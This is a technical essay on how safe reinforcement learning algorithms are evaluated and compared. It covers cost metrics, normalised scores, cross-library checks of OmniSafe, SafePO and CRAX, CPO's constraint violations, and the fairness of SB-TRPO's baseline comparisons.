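Testing a policy with its mean action, instead of actions sampled from the policy, can change its measured cost. Suppose an Ant's speed under sampled actions is normally distributed with a mean of 2.50 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.06, and the limit is 2.62. About 2.3% of steps then break the limit, which gives a cost of about 23 in a 1,000-step episode. If the mean action kept the speed steady at 2.50, the same policy would have a cost of 0. A Lagrangian method sets its penalty using the cost of sampled actions, so a test without sampling can make the policy look safer than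 it was in training. It can also make the policy look less safe, for example if a robot gets stuck inside a hazard that random movements would have helped it leave.

Researchers also have to choose between measuring the final policy and averaging over training. Imagine a run whose cost is 75 for the first half of training and 20 for the second. The final policy is within the limit of 25, but the average over training is 47.5. Tomilin and colleagues measure such violations separately:

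$$\mathrm{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(C(t) - d,\; 0\big)\,dt$$

C(t) is the cost per episode after t steps, d is the limit, and training runs from T₀ to T₁. The result is the average excess cost as a fraction of the limit. It is 1 for the run above but only 0.2 for a run with a constant cost of 30, even though that run's final policy exceeds the limit.

A final score can miss violations that happen during training. On CRAX's Humanoid Velocity task, PPO-Lag, the PID Lagrangian method and P3O all finished within the cost limit at the easiest level, but all three exceeded it during training. The limit was 25, and P3O exceeded it by more than 25 on average. OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots the distribution of reward and cost over all training episodes, so readers can see how often an algorithm broke the limit, which an average would not show.

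The number of test episodes determines how precisely researchers know a policy's cost. OmniSafe reports a cost of 25.80 for PPO-Lag on PointGoal1, with a standard deviation of 34.99. If individual episodes of one policy vary that much, the standard error of the average cost is about 11 with ten episodes and about 3 with 128. Extra test episodes do not show how a policy trained with another seed would behave.

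Small errors matter when a result is close to the limit. In CRAX's main results, FOCOPS earned the highest reward of any constrained method on the easiest Point Goal level, but its cost was 25.1, so Tomilin and colleagues counted it as unsafe. In a separate experiment with the same settings, three seeds and 300 million steps, its cost was 24.8, which would count as safe.

The choice between a CPU and a GPU can affect the simulated physics as well as the learning. CRAX's simulator, MJX, calculates contacts differently from the ordinary MuJoCo that Safety-Gymnasium's main tasks use. OmniSafe's advice to use a CPU applies to the training program, so following it does not remove this difference.

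### Scores relative to PPO and the limit

Ji and colleagues divide each algorithm's reward by plain PPO's reward on the same task, and its cost by the limit of 25. This puts tasks with very different rewards on a similar scale. A normalised cost above 1 means the policy exceeded the limit.

The normalised reward is hard to interpret when PPO does badly. On PointPush1, PPO earned only 0.82 and RCPO earned 4.35, so RCPO's normalised reward is 5.30. On PointCircle1, TRPO-Lag earned 90.87 and PPO earned 54.57, even though PPO was free to ignore the cost. An unconstrained agent should be able to do at least as well as a constrained one, so PPO's score there is what one PPO program achieved with one set of settings, not the best possible reward.

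Any change to that PPO program or its training length changes the normalised reward of every other algorithm. OmniSafe's PPO-Lag had a reward of 2,946 on HalfCheetahVelocity after ten million steps. Its normalised reward is 0.43 if divided by PPO's 6,922, but 0.84 if divided by PPO's 3,507. Ji and colleagues avoid most of this problem by also publishing the raw rewards and costs.

They also divide the average normalised reward by the average normalised cost to get a single score. This ratio can contradict the aim of safe reinforcement learning, because a policy that earns less reward can score higher by keeping its cost further below the limit than the constraint requires. For example, a policy with a normalised reward of 0.5 and a normalised cost of 0.5 gets a ratio of 1, while one with a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 1 gets only 0.9, although it earns more and still meets the limit.

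### Two protocols side by side

SafePO and CRAX use the same cost limit but differ in most other respects.

| | SafePO | CRAX |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit per episode | 25 | 25 |
| Training data | batches of 20,000 steps | 500 million steps in total |
| Test | ten evaluation iterations | 128 episodes with the final policy |
| Seeds | about three | ten |
| Main results | raw, and relative to PPO and the limit | raw, with 95% intervals in the charts |

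SafePO's hyperparameter list includes the batch size but not the total number of steps. CRAX uses 50 times as many steps as OmniSafe's longer runs. CRAX's averages should be more precise than SafePO's because it uses 128 episodes and ten seeds.

The shared cost limit of 25 is also stricter per step when episodes are longer. An episode lasts 200 steps in CRAX's Reach task and 2,000 in Velocity, so the limit allows an average cost of 0.125 per step in Reach and 0.0125 in Velocity.

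CRAX's protocol is not completely clear. Tomilin and colleagues write in their main text that they tested the final policy for 128 episodes, but in an appendix that the reported rewards and costs come from training. They do not specify whether the test used random or average actions. Their results for Reach also vary between tables. With the standard settings and 500 million steps, PPO-Lag earned a reward of 100.2 in the main results and 56.8 in the hyperparameter experiments, which used three seeds instead of ten. Chance may explain this difference, but the other four methods in both sets of results also scored higher in the main one, so the measurements may have differed too. On Point Goal, the two sets of rewards agree to within 1.

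### What a paper needs to state

For other researchers to compare their numbers with those in a paper, the paper has to give at least the following:

- the full task name with its suffix, the version of the task package, and the physics engine and its version
- the cost limit, the length of an episode, and whether the reported cost is a discounted or undiscounted total
- the library and its version, with a configuration file that lists every setting
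- the total number of training steps and the number of steps per batch
- whether the scores come from the final policy or from an average over training, and which part of training the average covers
- the number of test episodes, and whether the policy acted randomly or took its average action
- the number of seeds and the spread of results between them
- whether the simulation and the training ran on a CPU or a GPU
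- the raw reward and cost beside any normalised score, and the PPO result used for the normalisation

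## How a library is checked against papers and other libraries

A paper can report every setting and still have wrong results because of a bug in its code. Rerunning that code gives the same wrong results, so developers need other ways to check whether their implementation of PPO-Lag or CPO matches the published algorithm. The main checks, from roughly weakest to strongest, are unit tests and code review, line-by-line comparison with the original code, matching the results in the original paper, and comparison with a library that other people wrote.

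### What each check can catch

A unit test runs a small piece of code on an input with a known answer. For the Lagrange multiplier, a test could start λ at 0.001, supply a cost of 60, a limit of 25 and a learning rate of 0.035, and require the plain rule to return 1.226. This would catch a reversed sign. PKU-Alignment also uses automatic tools, which *OmniSafe* lists. GitHub Actions reruns the tests after a change, Pylint looks for common coding mistakes, and MyPy checks that functions receive the right type of data. But a discounted cost and an undiscounted one are both decimal numbers, so MyPy accepts either. A human reviewer could notice the difference, unless they misread the paper the same way the programmer did.

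An algorithm's original code contains the choices that its paper leaves out. Ji and colleagues wrote each SafePO algorithm to follow its paper, including the gradient flow, meaning which quantities the program treats as fixed when it computes a gradient. Where a widely accepted open-source version existed, they also compared the two line by line. This comparison reveals omissions, but matching the older code also copies its bugs. Matching lines can also behave differently in TensorFlow and PyTorch, because the two have different defaults, such as those for initial weights.

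Comparing a library's results with published ones tests the whole program at once, including the logging. However, two errors may cancel out, and the original tasks may have changed. For example, OpenAI's 2019 scores for Point and Car are no longer a valid target. *OmniSafe* claims that tests on Safety Gym and the velocity tasks confirmed that its results are consistent with the original papers, but it does not define how close a result must be to count as consistent.

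Comparing a library with an independent one can reveal a bug even in the authors' code, provided the second team worked from the paper. If the two libraries disagree, though, the comparison does not show which one is wrong.

| Error | Unit tests | Authors' code | Published results | Independent library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ falls when it should rise | likely to catch it | catches it | catches it | catches it |
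| the program compares a discounted cost with a limit meant for totals | misses it | catches it | probably catches it | catches it |
| the authors' own code has a bug, and the new code copies it | misses it | misses it | misses it | catches it |
| the paper omits a detail, and two teams fill it in the same wrong way | misses it | catches it | may catch it | misses it |

The ranking of these checks by strength is only rough. A library that copies a bug from the code behind a paper still matches the paper's results, because the same bug helped produce them.

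### OmniSafe beside Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3

PKU-Alignment compared seven of OmniSafe's algorithms with those in Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, two general libraries from other teams. *OmniSafe* calls this a stringent verification that gave confidence in the algorithms' reliability. The results for PPO on the six velocity tasks are below, with standard deviations.

| Robot | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 | Highest divided by lowest |
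|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 ± 658 | 2,607 ± 1,416 | 1,781 ± 781 | 2.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 ± 1,564 | 6,299 ± 1,692 | 5,075 ± 2,225 | 1.8 |
| Hopper | 2,680 ± 922 | 1,835 ± 862 | 839 ± 351 | 3.2 |
| Humanoid | 1,106 ± 608 | 677 ± 190 | 763 ± 170 | 1.6 |
| Swimmer | 113 ± 20 | 38 ± 9 | 274 ± 88 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d | 3,806 ± 1,547 | 3,748 ± 1,833 | 3,304 ± 706 | 1.2 |

The three libraries' results are close only on Walker2d. On Swimmer, Stable-Baselines3's score is seven times Tianshou's, and the gaps between the libraries are large compared with the spread of each library's results.

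The differences could have causes other than a bug in OmniSafe. Stable-Baselines3 used settings tuned for each robot, while OmniSafe used one set for all of them. Stable-Baselines3 also scored between 210 and 259 on Swimmer with TRPO, DDPG and TD3 (another off-policy algorithm), so its lead there probably comes from its settings rather than from anything particular to PPO. The different settings also make the comparison a poor test of correctness, because differential testing requires the same input for every program. The comparison's training curves cover one million steps, so some of the gaps may reflect how fast each agent learned.

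The comparison does support the weaker claim that OmniSafe's PPO code is unlikely to contain an error that stops it from learning, since it earned the most reward on four of the six robots and the least on only one. A smaller fault could easily go unnoticed. Engstrom and colleagues found that the standard additions to PPO together raised its reward by 17% to 20% on three robots. If OmniSafe lacked all of them, the loss would be smaller than most of the gaps in this table.

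The discrepancy is even larger for policy gradient, the simplest algorithm, which scored 2,769 on Ant in OmniSafe and 145 in Tianshou. This 19-fold gap suggests that something was wrong with one of the two set-ups, and a developer should find the cause before treating the comparison as a success. The table may also contain a copying error, because it gives Tianshou's natural policy gradient and TRPO exactly the same average on Walker2d, 3,372.59, but different standard deviations.

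With SAC, OmniSafe's rewards were within about 12% of Tianshou's on all six robots (for example, 5,456 against 6,012 on Ant and 3,598 against 3,547 on Hopper). This agreement is good evidence that OmniSafe's SAC implementation is sound.

All seven algorithms ignore cost, and the comparison reports only reward. It is some indirect evidence that the safe algorithms are implemented correctly, because they reuse the same code. For instance, OmniSafe's CPO inherits from its TRPO and uses a conjugate gradient function from a shared file. But the comparison does not test the cost advantages, the Lagrange multiplier λ, CPO's choice between its four cases, or the Sauté budget, so it would not reveal a bug that kept λ at zero.

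OmniSafe's documentation presents its own results for algorithms with constraints as evidence of high reliability. It lists reward and cost for 16 such algorithms on 14 tasks, without figures from the original papers or another library for comparison. Some of these results have also changed. On CarGoal1, the reward for PPO with a Sauté budget was −0.65 in the paper *OmniSafe* and is 7.12 in the documentation, while the reward for the TRPO version rose from 1.89 to 16.67. A proposed code change titled "update saute config and benchmarking results", listed in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / PKU-Alignment/omnisafe issues and pull requests*, probably explains the difference. If so, a researcher who beat the earlier baseline would have beaten a badly configured version of Sauté RL.

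### When better results are a warning

Ji and colleagues compared SafePO's versions of four constrained algorithms (CPO, TRPO-Lag, PPO-Lag and FOCOPS) on ten tasks with versions from safety-starter-agents, RL-Safety-Algorithms and the original FOCOPS code. They present the comparison as a check of correctness and conclude that SafePO "outperforms or achieves comparable performance with" the others.

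Outperforming another implementation is weak evidence of correctness. Two correct versions of an algorithm with the same settings should give similar results, so a large improvement is a discrepancy that needs an explanation. The FOCOPS results are an example. Each cell gives reward relative to plain PPO, then cost relative to the limit.

| Task | SafePO | Original FOCOPS code |
|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.04 / 1.21 | 0.53 / 6.02 |
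| CarGoal1 | 0.52 / 0.93 | 0.79 / 2.45 |
| PointButton1 | 0.25 / 1.53 | 0.70 / 3.74 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.56 / 1.32 | 0.81 / 1.53 |
| Ant Velocity | 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.39 |
| HalfCheetah Velocity | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.44 / 0.04 |
| Hopper Velocity | 0.66 / 0.30 | 0.74 / 0.53 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 0.71 / 0.93 | 0.73 / 0.43 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 0.47 / 1.30 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Walker2d Velocity | 0.50 / 0.68 | 0.48 / 0.74 |

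On CarButton1, where a wheeled robot has to press a series of buttons, the original FOCOPS code had a cost of about 150 per episode and earned half of PPO's reward. SafePO's version had a cost of about 30, which is safer but still over the limit, and it earned almost no reward, so it hardly learned the task. The comparison doesn't show which behaviour a correct implementation of FOCOPS should produce.

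On the velocity tasks, by contrast, the rewards are close on every robot except Swimmer. The original code stays within the limit on all six robots, while SafePO's exceeds it on Swimmer. *OmniSafe* credits the velocity tasks to the FOCOPS paper, so the original settings may suit those tasks and not navigation. That would explain the pattern without a bug in either program. Running both programs with the same settings would help to show whether the settings or a bug caused the differences.

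On PointGoal1, the older version of PPO-Lag in safety-starter-agents did better than SafePO's on both reward and cost, which does not fit the claim that SafePO is at least comparable. The older version also stayed within the cost limit on eight of the ten tasks, compared with seven for SafePO's.

SafePO's own results are also inconsistent. The cost of its FOCOPS on Walker2d is 0.68 of the limit in the comparison and 0.16 in the main results. Both values are within the limit, but at 0.68 the policy would have used most of its allowance, and at 0.16 very little.

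### How the summary ratio misleads

Ji and colleagues summarise each implementation by the ratio of its average normalised reward to its average normalised cost, but this ratio can be higher for the worse policy. On CarGoal1, SafePO's PPO-Lag had a reward of 0.43 and a cost of 0.39, a ratio of 1.10. The older version, in safety-starter-agents, had 0.52 for both, a ratio of 1.00. Both policies are within the cost limit and the older one earns 21% more reward, so it is the better solution to the stated problem despite its lower ratio.

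The table shows the size of this effect by adjusting the published figures so that every cost below the limit counts as exactly 1, and a policy gains nothing from being further below the limit.

| Algorithm | Implementation | Published ratio | Corrected ratio | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | SafePO | 0.56 | 0.42 | 6 of 10 |
| CPO | safety-starter-agents | 0.27 | 0.25 | 3 of 10 |
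| CPO | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.17 | 0.16 | 5 of 10 |
| TRPO-Lag | SafePO | 0.51 | 0.44 | 5 of 10 |
| TRPO-Lag | safety-starter-agents | 0.40 | 0.33 | 7 of 10 |
| TRPO-Lag | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.46 | 0.36 | 8 of 10 |
| PPO-Lag | SafePO | 0.64 | 0.40 | 7 of 10 |
| PPO-Lag | safety-starter-agents | 0.41 | 0.31 | 8 of 10 |
| FOCOPS | SafePO | 0.52 | 0.41 | 6 of 10 |
| FOCOPS | original code | 0.39 | 0.33 | 6 of 10 |

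SafePO still has the highest ratio for each algorithm, so the formula alone doesn't explain its lead. For PPO-Lag, the lead shrinks from more than half to about a third. PPO-Lag also goes from the best published ratio among SafePO's four algorithms to the worst corrected one, although the four corrected ratios are too close to rank with any confidence.

Even the corrected ratio averages over tasks, so it obscures violations on individual tasks. SafePO's TRPO-Lag scores better than the RL-Safety-Algorithms version on both ratios, but it exceeds the limit on five tasks, while the other version exceeds it on two. Counting the tasks on which an implementation stays within the limit is cruder, but it follows Ray and colleagues' rule of putting compliance before reward.

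### CPO in three libraries

Achiam and colleagues presented CPO in 2017 as the first general-purpose policy search method with a guarantee of near-compliance at every iteration, but it did worse than Lagrangian methods in Ray and colleagues' tests two years later. Achiam was an author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with the algorithm probably doesn't explain the result. The published ratios for the three implementations that Ji and colleagues tested were 0.56, 0.27 and 0.17, which suggests that CPO's performance depends heavily on the code.

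CPO and TRPO-Lag both build on TRPO, so comparing them within each library makes it easier to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the code. The middle columns show cost relative to the limit.

| Library | Algorithm | CarButton1 | CarGoal1 | PointButton1 | PointGoal1 | Velocity tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePO | CPO | 1.75 | 1.63 | 1.61 | 1.10 | 6 of 6 |
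| SafePO | TRPO-Lag | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.29 | 0.91 | 4 of 6 |
| safety-starter-agents | CPO | 3.65 | 2.49 | 3.01 | 1.99 | 3 of 6 |
| safety-starter-agents | TRPO-Lag | 0.78 | 1.04 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 4 of 6 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | CPO | 3.30 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 2.05 | 5 of 6 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | TRPO-Lag | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 4 of 6 |

On the four navigation tasks, CPO exceeded the limit in every library and always had a higher cost than TRPO-Lag. Bugs could explain this only if three teams had made similar mistakes. The more likely cause is something that all three programs share, such as CPO's approximations, which may work badly when the layout of hazards changes between episodes. To that extent, the 2019 finding has been replicated and can be attributed to the algorithm.

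How far CPO exceeds the limit depends more on the code. On PointButton1, SafePO's version exceeded it by 61% and the other two by more than 200%. On the velocity tasks, the libraries disagree about which method complies more often. CPO complied more often than TRPO-Lag in SafePO and RL-Safety-Algorithms but less often in safety-starter-agents.

Some of CPO's poor results probably don't come from CPO itself. On Humanoid, its reward was 5% of plain PPO's in safety-starter-agents, compared with 71% in SafePO. But TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag also earned only 5% and 7% in safety-starter-agents, so the cause is probably something all three algorithms share there, such as base code or default settings. CPO's ratio of 0.27 includes the effect of this shared problem.

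These results show that a user cannot rely on the 2017 theorem's guarantee in practice, but they do not refute the theorem. *GUARD* describes the guarantee as a limit on the worst-case violation, so the theorem allows some violation. The theorem also applies to the update as written, while the programs only approximate it.

The evidence has two further weaknesses. SafePO's developers ran all three libraries, and they presumably knew the best settings for their own code better than for the others. They also used only about three seeds. A more direct test would give all three libraries the same batch of experience and compare the resulting CPO updates. SafePO already logs several of the quantities this test would need, including gᵀH⁻¹g and the multipliers, so researchers could trace a disagreement to a particular step in the calculation.

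### Shared bugs and libraries that are not independent

A common objection to reference libraries is that shared code spreads bugs across the algorithms in a library and the papers that use the library. For example, an error in OmniSafe's conjugate gradient function could affect CPO and the other algorithms that share it.

Checking one library against another doesn't help much if the same people wrote both. *OmniSafe* and the paper by Ji and colleagues that introduced SafePO each have ten authors, and they share nine of them. The two libraries' results are very similar. Each cell gives raw reward, then raw cost.

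| Algorithm and task | SafePO | OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Humanoid Velocity | 9,118 / 959.8 | 9,116 / 960.4 |
| TRPO-Lag, Humanoid Velocity | 6,552 / 59.9 | 6,551 / 59.6 |
| CPO, Hopper Velocity | 1,713 / 12.1 | 1,714 / 13.4 |
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 20.5 / 27.4 | 20.5 / 28.8 |
| PID Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 8.2 / 26.3 | 8.4 / 25.7 |
| PPO-Lag, PointGoal1 | 12.5 / 37.6 | 13.0 / 25.8 |

The costs of TRPO-Lag on Humanoid differ by 0.3 between the two libraries, although OmniSafe's standard deviation for that result is 117. Two unrelated sets of training runs would rarely agree so closely. The libraries may share code, settings and seeds, or the published tables may draw on some of the same runs. Either way, the agreement is weak evidence that the code is correct. PPO-Lag on PointGoal1 is an exception, since its reported cost is just above the limit in one library and 50% above it in the other.

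Libraries from different institutions can also build on the same earlier code. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote GUARD, which has its own versions of CPO, PCPO and TRPO-Lag. But GUARD builds on Safety Gym, SafeRL-Kit and Spinning Up, an educational library by Joshua Achiam, the lead author of the CPO paper. It also gives every algorithm the same TRPO base, which makes comparisons between its safety methods fairer but means that any mistake in that base could affect all of them. FSRL's CPO uses data structures from Tianshou, so it has a different foundation from OmniSafe's CPO, and comparing those two would be more useful.

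### What the bug reports show

Defenders of shared libraries can reply that many users find bugs faster than one research group, and that a single fix reaches everyone. The public record gives this argument some support. Ecosyste.ms lists a user's report that automatic reset, which starts a new episode when the old one ends, was not enabled for OmniSafe's MuJoCo environments, and the same user submitted a fix. Several months later a core developer removed a duplicated reset, so the first fix may not have fully solved the problem.

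Another user corrected the loading of a normaliser, the component that rescales observations. A mistake there could make a saved policy behave differently from the trained one. Other changes corrected a formula in the TRPO documentation and added a missing λ elsewhere, which matters to anyone who reimplements an algorithm from those pages.

OmniSafe's changelog, as republished by the Python package security service Safety CLI, lists fixes to a "cost bug" and to a Lagrangian setting in CAP, a model-based safe algorithm. PKU-Alignment had added CAP in the same week, at the end of 2022. The changelog for a later version lists a fix to the performance of Simmer, a method related to Sauté RL, and new settings for Simmer and the PID methods. That version also updated the hyperparameters of the first-order algorithms, which include PPO and FOCOPS.

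A change can also replace much of an algorithm's implementation without changing its name. In 2023 a core developer switched OmniSafe's CRPO from PPO to TRPO, according to the title of the change in Ecosyste.ms's list. A paper that reports only "CRPO (OmniSafe)" could therefore refer to either of two quite different programs.

The developers and users of OmniSafe have found errors, including some that passed the earlier checks, but these records do not show how many remain or how much each fix changed the published results. A correction does not change the results in papers that used the older code unless somebody reruns their experiments. SafePO may retain errors for longer because its last change was in March 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms.

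A rewrite by another team can expose errors that years of maintenance have missed. CRAX reimplements safe algorithms in JAX with a different simulator, so bugs in OmniSafe's adapters or PyTorch code can't carry over to it. Tomilin and colleagues found that CRAX's PPO-Lag agreed with OmniSafe's on Ant Velocity. This is narrow evidence, but it covers the cost calculation and the multiplier, which the comparison with Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3 left out.

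A rewrite's independence depends on what its programmers consulted. If they settled an unclear point in a paper by reading OmniSafe's source, the new code may repeat OmniSafe's mistake. CRAX also has no version of CPO, so it cannot be used to check that method, which is the hardest case. But six of its seven safe methods are also in OmniSafe, so running the other five shared methods on Ant Velocity would be an easy way to extend the check.

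## How a new method is tested against library baselines

Researchers mostly use a library to find out whether a new method is better than established ones. Even when the baseline code is correct, the test can be unfair, because the new method may run on different code, receive more tuning, or be compared with baselines whose default settings suit another problem.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher has a new rule for adjusting the Lagrange multiplier λ and wants to know whether it improves on SafePO's PPO-Lag. A sound test has five steps:

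1. Rerun the baseline. Before changing anything, the researcher trains the unmodified PPO-Lag on PointGoal1 with a limit of 25 and compares its reward and cost with the published figures. If they disagree by more than different seeds can explain, something is wrong with the installation, the version or the settings.
2. Make the smallest possible change. The researcher copies the PPO-Lag file and edits only the lines that adjust λ, so both programs share the same networks, advantage estimates and logging.
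3. Tune both methods equally. If the new rule gets ten trial settings, PPO-Lag gets ten as well, on the same tasks and with the same number of seeds.
4. Test the added parts one by one. If the new rule has two components, the researcher runs it without the first and then without the second.
5. Release the modified library, along with the settings, seeds and commands behind every result.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) implemented *Sauté RL* in safety-starter-agents. They put the safety budget into a wrapper around the environment, so the learning code stayed almost the same. They compared budgeted versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC with the library's Lagrangian versions, using five seeds and 100 test episodes per policy.

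They also tested the method's two parts separately. One gives the agent its remaining budget as an observation, and the other applies a fixed penalty once the budget runs out. On a double pendulum, TRPO without the penalty behaved much like plain TRPO. Without the observation, the policy left much of its budget unused and did the task considerably worse. On a single pendulum, however, the method worked nearly as well without the observation. Test episodes there all began from almost the same position, so the remaining budget followed a similar course each time and the agent gained little from observing it. Tests on the single pendulum alone might have led them to drop the observation as useless.

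### Baselines from another codebase

Comparing a new method written in one codebase with baselines from another is risky, because a difference between implementations can be mistaken for an improvement in the method. For example, by Ji and colleagues' figures, the version of PPO-Lag in safety-starter-agents has a little over half the cost of SafePO's version on PointGoal1 and a 40% higher reward. Someone could give it a new name, compare it with SafePO's version, and claim those differences as the gains of a new method.

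A researcher who has to use two codebases can estimate this effect by running one baseline in both. Sootla and colleagues did something similar when they tried some of their environments with both Stable-Baselines3 and safety-starter-agents, and they saw no drastic differences in performance.

### SB-TRPO inside SafePO

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) built their method inside SafePO and compared it with ten baselines from the same library. They set the cost limit to 0 because they were interested in cases where no violation is acceptable, such as a robot that must never hit a person.

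CPO has trouble at this limit because it takes a recovery step whenever no permitted update would bring the cost to zero. Wagner and colleagues illustrate this with a small problem. An agent can enter a second state, where one action is safe and leads to the full reward while another incurs a cost. As long as the agent sometimes picks the bad action, entering is risky, so CPO never makes entering more likely. An agent that starts with a 30% chance of entering can never earn more than 30% of the best reward, although a perfectly safe policy would earn all of it.

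SB-TRPO asks each update for only part of the largest cost reduction within reach. It computes two TRPO steps, Δ_r, which improves reward as much as possible, and Δ_c, which reduces cost as much as possible. It then mixes them:

$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_r + \mu\,\Delta_c, \qquad \mu = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g_c^\top\Delta_r - \beta\, g_c^\top\Delta_c}{g_c^\top\Delta_r - g_c^\top\Delta_c}\right)$$

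g_c is the gradient of the cost, so g_cᵀΔ is the predicted change in cost from a step Δ. β is the fraction of the largest reduction that the update must achieve. Suppose Δ_r would raise the cost by 1 and Δ_c would lower it by 2. With β at 0.75, the update must lower the cost by 1.5, so μ is 2.5/3, or about 0.83. If Δ_r alone lowered the cost by 1.5, μ would be 0 and the update would be an ordinary TRPO step. With β at 1, the idealised rule is essentially the same as CPO's.

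Wagner and colleagues trained every method for 20 million steps, in 1,000 batches, with five seeds. They used the hardest level of five navigation tasks, plus the Hopper and Swimmer velocity tasks. They reported reward, cost, the share of cost-free episodes, and the "safe reward", which counts an episode's reward as zero if the episode has any cost. Each cell below gives the safe reward, then the share of cost-free episodes.

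| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag | CPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle2 | 7.5 / 99% | 7.5 / 86% | 11 / 81% | 0.96 / 99% | 7.1 / 94% |
| PointPush2 | 0.33 / 79% | −0.29 / 59% | −0.49 / 78% | −1.2 / 77% | 0.23 / 78% |
| CarPush2 | 0.38 / 71% | −0.13 / 65% | −0.19 / 89% | −1.3 / 93% | 0.29 / 76% |
| PointGoal2 | 1.6 / 68% | 1.3 / 47% | 0.09 / 79% | −1.3 / 86% | −0.02 / 64% |
| CarGoal2 | 1.4 / 66% | 1.2 / 45% | 0.23 / 75% | −0.73 / 82% | 0.36 / 52% |
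| Hopper Velocity | 860 / 100% | 510 / 58% | 72 / 60% | 880 / 100% | 110 / 98% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48 / 98% | 18 / 57% | 1.3 / 33% | −3.8 / 99% | 94 / 88% |

Among methods with at least 50% cost-free episodes, SB-TRPO had the highest safe reward on the four Push and Goal tasks. P3O trailed it by less than the spread between seeds on both Push tasks. PPO-Lag came close on both Goal tasks, but just under 50% of its episodes were cost-free. On Hopper, CPO did as well as SB-TRPO.

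No method came near zero cost on the hard navigation tasks. SB-TRPO incurred some cost in about a third of its episodes on PointGoal2, and its average cost there was 18. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding other safeguards before deploying such a policy.

### Defaults made for a limit of 25

Wagner and colleagues gave the baselines SafePO's default settings and changed only the cost limit. This treats the baselines alike, but SafePO's developers published their results at a limit of 25, and some of the defaults probably don't suit a limit of 0.

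The Lagrange multiplier, λ, is one example. The measured cost can't be negative, so at a limit of 0 it can never fall below the limit, and λ can only rise, as Wagner and colleagues point out. With Adam and SafePO's learning rate of 0.035, a steady cost would raise λ to 1 after about 29 updates and to about 35 by the end of their runs, when cost would have 97% of the weight. At a limit of 25, λ could fall again once the policy complied, so the same learning rate would do less harm.

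FOCOPS and CUP may have had the opposite problem. The settings list a starting value of 0.001 for ν, FOCOPS's cost multiplier, and a second value of 2, which is therefore probably an upper bound. Tomilin and colleagues allow ν to reach 100 in CRAX. A bound of 2 might be high enough for a cost limit of 25 but too low for a limit of 0. That would fit the results on PointGoal2, where CUP and FOCOPS had average costs of 110 and 88, the highest of all eleven methods.

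The multiplier does not explain everything. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag used the same multiplier settings, yet their average costs on PointGoal2 were 42 and 17.

CPO's result on PointGoal2 also suggests a failure of training rather than excessive caution. A robot that stood still would earn a reward of about zero and, in most episodes, incur no cost. CPO finished with a reward of −1.5 and a cost of 9.3. Wagner and colleagues measured both during the last training episodes, so some of that cost may come from random exploration.

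They also trained four baselines with a limit of 15 on four of the tasks. The results for three of them show how much the limit affects performance. Each cell again gives the safe reward and the share of cost-free episodes. C-TRPO is related to CPO but measures the distance between policies differently.

| Method | Limit | PointGoal2 | CarCircle2 | Swimmer Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | none | 1.6 / 68% | 7.5 / 99% | 48 / 98% |
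| CPO | 0 | −1.3 / 86% | 0.96 / 99% | −3.8 / 99% |
| CPO | 15 | 0.29 / 69% | 8.3 / 54% | 0.00 / 0% |
| C-TRPO | 0 | −2.2 / 88% | 0.54 / 97% | −18 / 97% |
| C-TRPO | 15 | 1.2 / 66% | 11 / 69% | 0.05 / 1% |
| RCPO | 0 | −0.01 / 85% | 10 / 90% | 7.0 / 67% |
| RCPO | 15 | 1.0 / 71% | 9.4 / 61% | 0.00 / 0% |

On PointGoal2, the higher limit brings C-TRPO and RCPO close to SB-TRPO, so most of the gap at a limit of 0 came from the choice of limit. On Swimmer, a limit of 15 is far too lax, and almost every episode incurs some cost. Wagner and colleagues estimate that learning requires tolerating a cost of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks but well below 1 on the velocity and circle tasks.

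They take this as an argument against positive limits, since somebody would have to choose a new one for each task. That is a good reason to state the requirement as zero, but a weaker reason to give every baseline an internal limit of zero. A researcher could treat the internal limit as a setting, try values such as 0, 1, 5 and 15, and still judge the resulting policies by their cost-free episodes. SB-TRPO used the same β of 0.75 on every task, so it would still be more convenient even if the baselines performed as well. The experiment shows that SB-TRPO beats SafePO's defaults at a limit of 0 on several tasks, but it doesn't show how well the baselines could do on those tasks if tuned.

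### What else differed from CPO

The most informative baseline for SB-TRPO would be SB-TRPO itself with β set to 1, because its idealised rule then matches CPO's and the rest of the code stays the same. Wagner and colleagues tested values of β from 0.6 to 0.9.

The CPO baseline differs from SB-TRPO in more than the update rule. SB-TRPO runs 50 conjugate gradient iterations and allows up to 100 line search attempts, compared with 15 of each for CPO. SB-TRPO's damping is 0.02 and CPO's is 0.1, so in directions where the matrix H has an eigenvalue of 0.01, damping shrinks SB-TRPO's solution threefold and CPO's elevenfold. These differences could affect the result, and CPO could have used SB-TRPO's settings.

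The main version of SB-TRPO also has no value network and judges an action by the rewards and costs that followed it. Wagner and colleagues tested this choice separately. With a value network and the same β, SB-TRPO's safe reward on PointGoal2 rose from 1.6 to 5.0, but the share of cost-free episodes fell from 68% to 51%. Raising β to 0.8 returned both figures to about their original levels.

They conclude that the two versions offer similar trade-offs after a small adjustment. That seems right for three of the four tasks they tested, but not for Swimmer, where the version without a value network had a safe reward of 48 and the version with one had 0.67 and 18 at the two values of β. On PointGoal2, changing β by 0.05 can also cut the safe reward by two thirds in the version with a value network, so the method may be more sensitive to β than they suggest.

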